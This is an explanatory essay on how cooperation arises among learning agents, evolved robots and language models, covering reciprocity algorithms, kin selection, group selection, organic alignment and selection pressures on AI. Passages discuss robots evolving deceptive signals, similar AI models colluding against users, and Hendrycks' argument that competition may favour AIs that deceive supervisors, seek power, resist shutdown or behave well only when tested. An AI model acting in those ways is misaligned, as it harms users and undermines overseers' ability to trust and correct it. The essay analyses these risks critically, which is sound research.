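Two programs that read each other's code may run forever without choosing a move if each has to determine the other's move before choosing its own. The same happens if one program is designed to copy its opponent and the other to do the opposite. Danielson wrote an approximate constrained maximizer that cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate, and defects against programs that always defect. It still cannot complete a game with every possible opponent.

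Danielson then found a more successful program, which he called a reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate in return and would defect if it didn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reciprocal cooperators and constrained maximizers do equally well against constant defectors, constrained maximizers and their own copies. But against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, the constrained maximizer earns 3 and the reciprocal cooperator earns 5, because the reciprocal cooperator defects.

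This result is awkward for the view that morality can be derived from self-interest. Danielson's programs did restrain themselves in single encounters with others that did the same. But the program that exploited the innocent scored higher, and the payoffs provide no grounds for objecting to that.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

Rapoport and Danielson wrote their strategies by hand. Agents that learn from rewards have to discover reciprocity, and they usually don't. At the start of training, both agents act more or less at random. Against a random partner, defecting yields twice the reward of cooperating, and the partner doesn't retaliate, so each agent learns to defect. Once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating earns 0 instead of 1, so it learns to stop. To escape this, both agents would have to become conditional cooperators at about the same time.

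In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich showed this in games closer to ordinary video games. In Coins, two players move around a small grid where coins of each player's colour appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents trained on their own scores learned to take every coin. Agents that remember past moves can retaliate, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and learning can still end there.

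Agents can learn to avoid mutual defection. The price-setting agents described earlier learned to retaliate and reconcile, though only after very long training. The problem is also specific to agents that learn from scratch, since a language model's training data already includes descriptions of tit-for-tat.

### Building tit-for-tat into a learning agent

Copying the partner's last move doesn't work as a strategy in Coins, because no single move counts as cooperation or defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead trained two complete policies, one by rewarding each agent with the sum of both players' scores and the other by rewarding each agent with only its own score. The agents trained on the summed score collected only coins of their own colour.

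Their agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner's move differs from the one that policy recommends, the agent simulates how the game would probably continue after each of the two moves. The difference in the partner's expected score is what the partner gained by deviating. The agent adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

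The agents played a tournament of Coins. The table shows the score each agent earned when paired with a copy of itself, how much worse it did against a selfish partner than a selfish agent would have, and how much its partner gained by cooperating instead of acting selfishly.

| Agent | Score with its own copy | Exposure to a selfish partner | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy only | 68 | −58 | −41 |
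| Selfish policy only | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The learned version of tit-for-tat kept most of the benefit of cooperation and was the only one of these agents that made cooperation its partner's better choice. A selfish agent learning the game from scratch came to cooperate when paired with it, but learned to exploit an unconditional cooperator.

Measuring the partner's gains instead of comparing moves was essential. An alternative agent that switched permanently to the selfish policy after any unexpected move behaved almost exactly like a defector, because it treated harmless differences in route as betrayal. The approach depends on the designers defining cooperation as the highest total score. This is reasonable in a symmetric game like Coins, but Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that other situations may call for a different goal, such as an equal division.

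### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

Another solution is for an agent to take into account that its partner is learning too. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this idea in 2018 with LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while treating its partner's policy θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's learning is about to make.

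That change depends on how the first agent behaves. If it answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, the partner will become more cooperative at its next update, which benefits the first agent. An agent that looks one update ahead can therefore discover that reciprocity is in its own interest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play something like tit-for-tat.

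LOLA has to know or assume how its partner learns, which is unrealistic with an unfamiliar partner. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues partly removed this limitation in work presented in 2025. Their agents use a long record of past play, which contains evidence of the partner's learning, and are trained on rewards that reflect the partner's later changes. They also offer an explanation of why cooperation emerges. An agent that can shape a simple learner's behaviour learns to extort it, much like Press and Dyson's extortioner. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other toward cooperation. In 2026 Marissa Weis, Meulemans and colleagues reported a similar process in agents that had trained with many partners and adapted to new ones during play. These agents had no built-in assumptions about how their partners learn.

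These methods make selfish learners much better at reaching cooperation, but the agents stay selfish. Each agent influences its partner's learning only to increase its own reward. A partner whose behaviour the agent cannot or need not shape does not benefit from this.

### Cooperating with people

A partner that takes thousands of rounds to learn is of little use to a human, so Jacob Crandall and colleagues looked for algorithms that establish cooperation quickly and in many kinds of game. They compared 25 existing algorithms in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Generalised tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently across other two-player games. S++ did best overall. It chooses among a set of ready-made strategies according to how well they are working.

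S++ cooperated well with its own copies, but with people it reached mutual cooperation in less than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either. The researchers then let S++ exchange simple, non-binding messages from a fixed list, such as a proposal to cooperate or a complaint about a betrayal, and called the new version S#. Across three studies, 220 participants played 472 repeated games. In the final study, which hid the partner's identity, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between people and between people and S#. Many participants could not tell whether they were playing with a person.

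Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than pairs of people did. S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it had announced, whereas many people tried to gain an advantage or broke their word. Such reliability would be valuable in a real partner. But S#'s method for selecting strategies is also good at exploiting weak opponents, so S# does not cooperate reliably with everyone who would benefit.

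### The Bayesian Reciprocator

All of the hand-written strategies above respond to what a partner did. People also ask why, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built this into an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which tries to work out what its partners value. It chooses the action with the highest utility, defined as

U = (own payoff) + Σ (other player's payoff × belief that this player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator).

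The belief is a probability between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Suppose an agent named Bob can give up 1 unit of payoff so that Alice gains 3. At the starting belief, giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to him, so he gives. He will stop if his belief falls below one third.

The agent updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule, so an explanation becomes more probable the better it predicts what happened. Suppose Bob's other two hypotheses are that Alice is purely selfish or that she is altruistic toward everyone, each with a probability of 25%, and that people do the opposite of what they intend one time in 40. If Alice moves first and keeps her money, she is either selfish or made a mistake. The probability that she is selfish rises to about 93%, and the probability that she is a reciprocator falls to about 5%. If she keeps her money after Bob has kept his, she may simply be responding to his behaviour,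 so her choice doesn't help him tell whether she is a reciprocator or selfish. The agent can therefore recognise a justified refusal, which it could not do by only counting refusals.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in small evolving populations. A program generated a new game for every encounter, with different costs, benefits and options, so no strategy could rely on moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect". At an error rate of 2.5%, Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type when each pair met at least three times, and selfish players dominated when pairs met less often. When pairs met nine times, Bayesian Reciprocators remained more common than selfish players up to an error rate of about 30%.

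The same agent also used indirect reciprocity. When players met only once but everyone could watch, cooperation survived even if players carried out the wrong action more than 20% of the time. But when observers misperceived what had happened only 7.5% of the time, selfish players took over, because observers who had seen different things formed conflicting opinions without realising it.

In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, Forgiver and an extortion strategy under most of the conditions tested. It tolerated two to three times the error rate at which simpler cooperative strategies collapsed. It becomes more forgiving as it grows more confident in a partner, so a single lapse does less damage late in a relationship than early on.

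This seems to contradict Axelrod's finding that elaborate inferences about opponents do badly, but the Bayesian Reciprocator may have had an easier task than Axelrod's contestants. Its list of hypotheses included every type of player in the tournament. The selfish players in the generated games also chose whatever gave them the highest payoff in the current encounter, so none of them built up trust in small exchanges in order to betray it in a large one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player cannot fake the behaviour of a Bayesian Reciprocator without becoming one, but a patient deceiver could fake it until the stakes were high enough. The experiments do not show how the agent would fare against such a player.

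The agent is closer to having an ethical disposition than tit-for-tat is, because it directly considers other players' welfare when it chooses. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator", since it values only those it takes to be like itself. If it becomes certain that someone is an unconditional altruist, it gives that person's welfare no weight. Someone who has never had a chance to act keeps the starting weight of 0.5, so the agent would accept a loss of 1 to spare a helpless stranger a loss of 10. It would not do this for a stranger it knew to be selfish, however great the need.

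### Unfair bargains and strangers

Even when reciprocity sustains cooperation, it does not determine how the players divide the gains. The folk theorem is a family of results in game theory showing, roughly, that almost any pattern of play can be stable if the players care enough about the future and each gets more than they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, suppose that Ann defects in every other round while Ben always cooperates, and that both will defect forever if either deviates. Ann averages 4 per round and Ben averages 1.5, yet this arrangement is as stable as an equal one. With a 0.9 chance of another round, Ben cannot gain by defecting at any point, because permanent mutual defection would leave him with 1 per round.

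A designer who relies on repeated play therefore still has to supply a standard of fairness or accept whatever bargain the agents reach. That bargain may depend on the agents' starting points, the order in which they learn and their skill at extortion, and it may exclude anyone too weak to retaliate.

Reciprocity also requires partners to recognise one another. If a defector can return under a new name, tit-for-tat will cooperate with it each time and fall 5 points behind in every first round. Defecting first against all strangers would prevent this, but then two honest strangers would never start cooperating. The problem matters for software agents because they are easy to copy and may have many accounts. A lasting identity makes retaliation and reputation possible, but someone outside the agents' exchanges usually has to provide it.

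## Kinship, parental care and the selection of groups

A newborn baby cannot return a favour or punish neglect, so reciprocity does not explain why its parents feed it. Biologists explain parental care mainly by the genes that parents and children share. Shared genes also explain much of the help that animals give other relatives, and the same reasoning can be used to predict whom machines in an evolving population would help.

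### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a tendency to help relatives will spread. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's expected number of offspring by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*. The tendency spreads if

*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is the relatedness of the two. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's genes than a random member of the population would be. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings or a parent and child, and 1/8 for first cousins.

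For example, suppose an animal gives up one expected offspring so that a full sibling can have three more. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring given up, so a gene for this behaviour spreads. If the recipient is a first cousin, *rb* is only 0.375 and the gene dies out. The cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the gene to spread.

The rule concerns biological altruism and applies whatever the helper's motive, so it covers worker ants as well as devoted parents. Relatedness is a statistical quantity. A helper and a recipient usually carry the same genes because of family descent, but anything else that brings carriers together has the same effect. This matters for machines, which have no families but are easy to copy.

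### Altruism in evolved robots

Biologists can rarely measure the benefit *b* and cost *c* of altruism in living animals. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved simulated robots so that they could set both values.

Groups of eight small wheeled robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's 33 genes set the strengths of the network's 33 connections. Two of the network's three outputs drove the wheels. The third determined whether the robot kept or gave away the reward for an item it had delivered. A robot that kept the reward earned *c*. If it gave the reward away, it earned nothing and the other seven robots divided *b* equally.

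Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. Eight copies of one robot made a group with a relatedness of 1, eight robots drawn at random made a group with a relatedness of 0, and mixtures of clones gave values in between. Each population had 200 groups. The more reward a robot collected, the more likely it was to pass on its genes, with some mutation and recombination. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

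The robots started with random genes and shared about half their items. Sharing then rose to a high level whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and fell to a low level whenever *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favored neither more sharing nor less, and the populations drifted to very different levels. The most extreme treatment set *c*/*b* at 0.01, so an item worth 1 to the robot that found it was worth 100 to the rest of the group. Unrelated robots still shared almost nothing, while robots with a relatedness of only 0.25 shared nearly everything.

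Hamilton's original derivation assumes that each gene has a small effect, but in two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, more than 40% of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. Hamilton's rule still made correct predictions. However, the researchers kept the cost and benefit of sharing an item the same no matter what the other robots did, which is simpler than what happens in nature.

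None of these robots could recognise its relatives, because they all looked alike and their networks had no memory of past encounters. An evolved altruist would therefore go on sharing if someone moved it to a group of strangers, although selection would gradually remove the tendency if its descendants stayed there. The robots could not detect need either, and shared because sharing had helped spread their ancestors' genes.

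*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes earlier experiments from the same laboratory, in which groups of ten robots foraged for tokens and could work alone or together. One robot could push a small token and earn 1 point for itself. A large token needed at least two robots and earned 1 point for every member of the group, or 10 in total. When only large tokens were available, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 runs. When both kinds were available, unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, which gave the pusher the same reward and were easier to move. Related robots evolved to push the large ones together, at some loss to themselves.

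Robots may evolve to actively avoid helping unrelated partners. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots foraged in pairs. Helping became common over 500 generations when each robot's partner was its own clone. With random partners, robots ended up helping less often than they would have by chance.

Robots in competition also evolved to withhold information without being programmed to do so. Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller reported in 2009 on robots that foraged for food and could emit a blue light that others could see. At first the robots flashed at random, but successful foragers gathered around the food, so the light was brightest there and led competitors to it. Selection soon favoured robots that gave off less light near food. The robots never went completely dark, because hiding the light brought less benefit as the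 light became less informative. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal and robot behaviour, notes that deceptive signalling also emerged in related experiments, even though the robots were very simple and no programmer had to write the deception in.

### What could count as kinship among AIs

Two copies of the same model are the closest thing to clones in present-day AI, because they have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. If developers keep or discard a model based on how all its copies perform together, Hamilton's rule applies with a relatedness of 1. A copy that gives up its own task to help another copy succeed at a more valuable one then makes the developers more likely to keep the model.

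Agents that are not copies of each other can still share what they have learned. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review of work on robots that learn from each other, reports that robots can lower their own chance of survival to help those with which they exchange information. The exchanged information seems to act like shared genes.

Similarity can also lead to cooperation without any selection, if agents reason about it. A player in a prisoner's dilemma who is certain that the partner will make the same choice has only two outcomes to consider, and mutual cooperation is the better one. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues extended this idea in 2023 to agents that are similar but not identical. In their model, each player submits a policy that chooses a move after receiving a measure of how different the two policies are. They assumed that an accurate measure would be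 available.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, looked at how language models respond to such numbers and how one might measure similarity in practice. In their model of the reasoning, an agent that considers changing its move believes that its partner will make the same change with probability *s*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the calculation runs as follows:

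- If both players are defecting, an agent that switches to cooperation expects to earn 3*s*. This is better than its present 1 if *s* is above 1/3.
- If both are cooperating, an agent that switches to defection expects *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*. This is worse than its present 3 if *s* is above 1/2.

When *s* is above 1/2, mutual cooperation is therefore stable and mutual defection is not. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Critics say an agent should consider only what its choice will cause, and cooperating does not cause a separate partner to cooperate.

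Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with a stated similarity to the other player of between 0% and 100%. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, then fell as similarity rose further. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so small differences mean little.

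In their written reasoning, the models regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the players' total welfare. As the similarity figure rose, they increasingly argued that their partner would choose as they did. This suggests that their behaviour was not motivated by kindness toward their own kind.

The source of the score made little difference. The researchers told five of the models that the score came from one of ten tests, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and scientific knowledge. Two of the "tests" were die rolls and coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised these as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

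Models also tended to overestimate how similar they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the models' answers differed so much that a similarity score based on agreement led them to defect almost every time. When they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they gave much higher scores and obtained about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls such cooperation "poorly grounded". An agent that cooperates because of a random number is easy to exploit, since anyone who can supply the number can influence what the agent does.

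Humans have little to gain from any of these forms of kinship. A person shares no weights with a language model and is unlikely to reach the same decisions in the same way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) observes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. He states Hamilton's inequality backwards, but the correct version supports his point. If relatedness is zero, *rb* is zero however much the human would benefit, so kin selection cannot favour AIs helping humans. Kin selection could make AIs favour one another, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties.

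### Maternal instincts

Some researchers would like to build in the care that kinship would not supply. Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he argued people will not be able to keep machines permanently subservient once the machines are more intelligent than people. He modeled the relationship on a mother and baby, because a baby strongly influences what a much more capable adult does. He also hoped that countries would cooperate on this research, since all of them want AI to support people and not replace them.

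Hinton returned to the idea at a later conference in Toronto, where, BetaKit reported, he said that AIs should care more about us than about themselves, and that only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far." In October 2026 he compared the relationship to that of a mother and child again at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. He wanted the commitment to human wellbeing to last even in systems that can modify their own programming, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026).

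Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system could act only to achieve the goals its designers gave it, subject to guardrails built into its architecture. Some guardrails would be broad, such as empathy and subservience to humans, and others would be simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to instincts, and notes that the parental drives evolution gave many animals sometimes lead them, as a side effect, to care for helpless young of other species.

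The two proposals are less alike than LeCun suggests. Hinton expects subservience to fail, while LeCun includes it among the guardrails. The difference would matter whenever people gave an order that was bad for them. A mother takes a knife away from a toddler who wants to keep it, and an AI with maternal instincts might overrule an adult in the same way.

The main objection is that nobody has shown how to build such instincts. IBTimes UK describes Hinton's idea as theoretical, and researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligent system would consistently put human safety first. Evolution offers limited help as a model, because parental care spread by benefiting the parents' own genes, and an AI's care for humans would have no such advantage. Parental instincts also depend on cues that can mislead. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick much larger than itself because the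 chick begs like a nest full of warblers. Similarly, an AI rewarded for signs of human contentment could learn to produce those signs whether or not people were content.

Human parental love is also partial. Parents who would give up almost anything for their own child routinely buy small luxuries with money that could have saved someone else's child. An AI that copied this feature might be devoted to its owner's family and care very little about anyone else. Still, LeCun's remark about other species shows why the idea is attractive, since parents' care sometimes extends to creatures that can never repay them.

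### Selection between groups

Charles Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. In modern terms, this is group selection, in which a trait can spread because groups with more of it do better, even though individuals who have it are at a disadvantage within their group.

Suppose that everyone starts with a fitness of 10 and gains 5 times the share of altruists in their group, and that altruists lose 1 by helping. There are two groups of 100, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20.

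| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruists at the start** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Offspring per altruist** | 13 | 10 | |
| **Offspring per non-altruist** | 14 | 11 | |
| **Altruists' offspring** | 1,040 | 200 | 1,240 |
| **Non-altruists' offspring** | 280 | 880 | 1,160 |
| **Altruists in the next generation** | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The share of altruists falls within both groups but rises in the whole population, because the group with more altruists grows faster and so makes up a larger part of the next generation.

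Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. On average, altruists live in groups that are 68% altruist, and non-altruists live in groups that are 32% altruist. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within groups, *r*. With a benefit *b* of 5, *rb* is 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1. If the groups had started with 60 and 40 altruists, *r* would have been only 0.04 and *rb* 0.2, and the altruists' share would have fallen from 50% to 48.3%. Altruism can therefore spread between groups only if altruists are concentrated enough in some of them.

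Altruism lasts only if some process keeps bringing altruists together, such as relatives staying close to one another or altruists choosing each other as partners. If the two groups never exchange members, altruists keep declining inside each one and eventually disappear from both. If all the offspring mix and then form new groups at random, the groups will be nearly alike and altruists will still decline.

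War can have a similar effect. If the first group in the example had wiped out the second and taken its land, the altruists' share would have risen from 50% to 80% at once, compared with a gain of 1.7 points through peaceful growth. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modeled this possibility for early human groups in 2007. Members could be altruistic or selfish toward their own group, and tolerant or hostile toward outsiders. Hostile members lost the benefits of peaceful dealings with other groups, and fighting for one's group was dangerous. Under conditions the researchers thought likely for early humans, neither altruism nor hostility would have spread alone, but they could spread together because hostility led to wars, which groups with many altruists willing to fight tended to win.

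Choi and Bowles called the combination of altruism toward one's own group and hostility toward other groups parochial altruism. Their model shows that it could have evolved through conflict between groups, but not that it did. The model also identifies a risk in breeding cooperative agents through contests between teams, as researchers have done to evolve intrinsic rewards. If a team can win by harming its rivals, the contest will reward loyalty and aggression together. A designer could reduce the risk by scoring each team on a separate task and deducting points for any harm to outsiders.

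Hendrycks expects group selection to work against humans. Chimpanzees are often generous to members of their own troop and vicious toward others, and he thinks AIs are more likely to see one another as part of their group than to see us as part of it. A group of humans and AIs would also need some advantage over a group of AIs alone. It has one as long as people contribute something that AIs cannot, and Hendrycks doubts that they always will.

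### Organic alignment

The research company Softmax hopes to bring humans and AIs into the same group. One of its founders, Emmett Shear, also co-founded Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on one another adopt the overarching goal of their group's healthy development and flourishing. The company contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, its name for making an AI obey a person or follow rules. It argues that this second approach fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and that this becomes more likely as the AI becomes more intelligent than whoever is in charge.

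Softmax's main model is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share the goal of keeping the organism alive. Softmax also points to animal packs, forests, families and nations. Shear adds that alignment is never finished, because family members have to keep adjusting to each other for as long as the family lasts.

Softmax trains agents by reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds with many other agents. The first goal is for them to learn to align in small groups. Each successful group would then act as a single larger agent, and these larger agents would learn to align with one another. The company hopes that after several such stages, the agents could enter into organic alignment with people.

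In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, an interview released in December 2025, Shear compared this to training a language model. A model first learns from an enormous variety of text and then specialises in, say, writing emails. Softmax wants agents to experience similarly varied social situations, with teams that form and break up and rules that change, before it trains them for a particular setting. He expects this to improve their theory of mind, including their ability to foresee how others will interpret their behaviour and how their own goals might change.

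This training could well improve agents' social understanding, but that is only part of an ethical disposition. Someone who understands other people's goals can use that knowledge to help or swindle them. Shear's games award points for successful competition as well as cooperation, so the training would also have to make the agents care about the people they understand.

Another weakness of the comparison with the body is that people and AIs share neither genes nor reproduction. Nearly all the cells in a human body, by contrast, descend from one fertilised egg, so they are clones with a relatedness close to 1. Most of them can pass on their genes beyond the body only by helping the reproductive cells. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts extreme altruism among them.

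A better biological precedent would be the mitochondria that power our cells. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, unrelated to the cells that took them in. The two now reproduce together, and neither can survive without the other. Softmax's definition requires mutual dependence, so the proposal may not need kinship. But it does need AIs to keep depending on people, and the company's account does not explain why increasingly capable agents would.

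Bodies also get cancer, as the host of Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* pointed out in an interview recorded in July 2025. Shear accepts the comparison, and said on Twitter that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, while failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. In his view, an AI that tries to grow without limit and take control of everything has already become cancerous. He thinks a healthy system would need something like an immune system, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that a good future would include an AI police force to track down bad AIs. Such a system would still be vulnerable if attack turned out to be much easier than defence, just as a single cancerous cell line can kill a body whose other cells all behave properly.

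Other critics replied to *Alignment first, intelligence later*, an online post in favour of Softmax's approach. One pointed out that human societies align themselves organically yet have produced Stalin and Mao, and worried that AIs might come to view humans as parasites on the larger whole. Another wanted AIs that follow a precise specification and accept correction, and could not see how training in simulated worlds would produce them. A defender agreed that it could not, but said that it was not meant to, because any written specification of goodness is an imperfect model that will fail in circumstances that are unfamiliar enough. The defender concluded that the only safe AI is one that chooses to care about people. This may be a good reason to distrust specifications, but it does not show that growing up in a group produces the right kind of care. According to Shear, the AI theorist Eliezer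 Yudkowsky agrees that organic alignment would work in principle but thinks there is no chance of achieving it.

Softmax has so far published more argument than evidence. Its *Writing* page, which lists essays and research up to October 2026, has no paper on how the agents trained in Softmax's own worlds behave. In October 2026, Shear and his co-founder David Bloomin added *Origins of Trust*, about where trust in AI systems comes from, and *The Field of AI Alignment*, a survey of the main approaches and their weaknesses. An April 2026 piece compares language models on a question about pressing a red or a blue button. Shear says the company has made interesting progress, and its *Media* page lists a July 2025 technical talk on using reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation. Outsiders would need experimental results to judge whether the agents treat anyone beyond their own group well.

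### Would selection favour selfish AIs?

Hendrycks argues that selection will tend to produce AIs that act against human interests, even if many developers try to prevent it. Natural selection requires variation, retention of traits across generations, and differences in how successfully variants spread. AI development has all three. Companies adapt agents to different purposes, new systems inherit much from older ones, and businesses copy the systems that perform best. AI generations could also be extremely short, which would allow many rounds of selection.

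Hendrycks's next premise is that competition rewards selfish traits. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so he expects it to do better and spread. Deceiving supervisors, acquiring power and resisting shutdown could offer similar advantages. Even if some developers built altruistic AIs, less altruistic ones from other developers would outcompete them.

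He then considers whether the mechanisms that made humans cooperative would prevent this. He has doubts about kinship and group selection, and he argues that reciprocity would protect people only while they had something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. More intelligent AIs might also discover moral truths by reasoning, but this would protect us only if such truths exist, are good for humans, and guide what the AIs do.

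"Selfish" here has a broader meaning than usual. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. An AI can therefore behave selfishly by helping people develop more intelligent AIs that are also harder to understand, even if it is only doing what they asked. Selection could produce many such traits without producing an AI that wants anything for itself. The success of these traits is therefore not enough to support Hendrycks's further prediction that the most influential AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

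The argument also assumes that selfishness is an advantage, which depends on the rules under which agents compete. In CoopEval, a project Tewolde describes, six language models played several social dilemmas under different arrangements. The researchers then simulated selection by making models with higher payoffs more common. Scores range from 0, when everyone defects, to 1 for full cooperation.

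| Arrangement | Score before selection | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **A mediator that can choose moves for the players** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts that transfer payoffs** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without any arrangement, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With each of the three other arrangements in the table, selection brought the population close to full cooperation. These results count against the idea that selection among AIs must favour defection. They are much weaker evidence that people would be safe, because all the players were language models. Tewolde warns that agents might cooperate at the expense of others, so a designer would have to give the people affected some say in the contracts or penalties.

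People can also choose which systems to copy. Wolves are not kin to humans, but people bred the tamer ones over generations and produced dogs, many of which are gentle with children. Hendrycks would reply that competing companies cannot afford to select for gentleness if a more ruthless agent earns more. But he does not think this outcome is inevitable, and he recommends better objectives for AIs, inspection of their internal workings, and regulation. Regulation could reverse the ruthless agent's advantage in his example if the penalties for breaking the law and the chance of detection were high enough.

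Breeding for gentleness would be harder with AIs than it was with dogs. An aggressive dog will usually show its temperament sooner or later, and it does not know that its owner is deciding whether to breed from it. An AI that can recognise a test may behave gently until the developers have chosen it. Selection would then favour AIs that behave well when tested, and some of those might behave very differently afterwards.

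## Giving learning agents a stake in the welfare of others

Selection takes many generations to make agents help one another, and it may favour loyalty to the wrong group. A designer can work faster by giving a single learning agent an intrinsic reward that depends on how well other agents are doing.

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed a similar account of people in 1978. In their theory, players first transform the payoffs of a game to reflect how much they value other people's results, and then act on the transformed payoffs. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 values the other's payoff as much as their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to this player, mutual defection is worth 2, and the two mixed outcomes are worth 5 each. Cooperating is better whatever the partner does, which leaves the player open to exploitation by a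 partner who defects every time.

### Inequity aversion

A dislike of unequal outcomes is a more guarded motive. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for it in 1999, and researchers have since used it to explain how people behave in laboratory games about sharing and punishment. For two players it is

U = own payoff − α × (how much more the other has) − β × (how much more the player has).

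With two players, only one penalty can apply at a time. With more players, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted the formula for learning agents. It loosely compares α to envy and β to guilt, though an agent does not have to feel either.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and finishes 5 ahead, so the outcome is worth 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, with no penalty, so cooperating is the best reply to cooperation if β is above 0.4. A player who cooperates with a defector earns 0 and finishes 5 behind, so that outcome is worth −5α. Mutual defection is worth 1, so it remains stable however large the two weights are.

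With α at 1 and β at 0.6, for example, the outcomes are worth the following to the row player.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −5 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which the only reason to defect is a lack of trust. The trust required depends on envy. With these weights, cooperating is better only if the partner is more than 86% likely to cooperate. If α were 0, the threshold would be 50%.

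### Cleanup and Harvest

Most real dilemmas have no move labelled "cooperate", so Hughes and colleagues used two games in which agents must learn what cooperation involves. Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps and earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Each agent sees only the 15 by 15 squares around it. An agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

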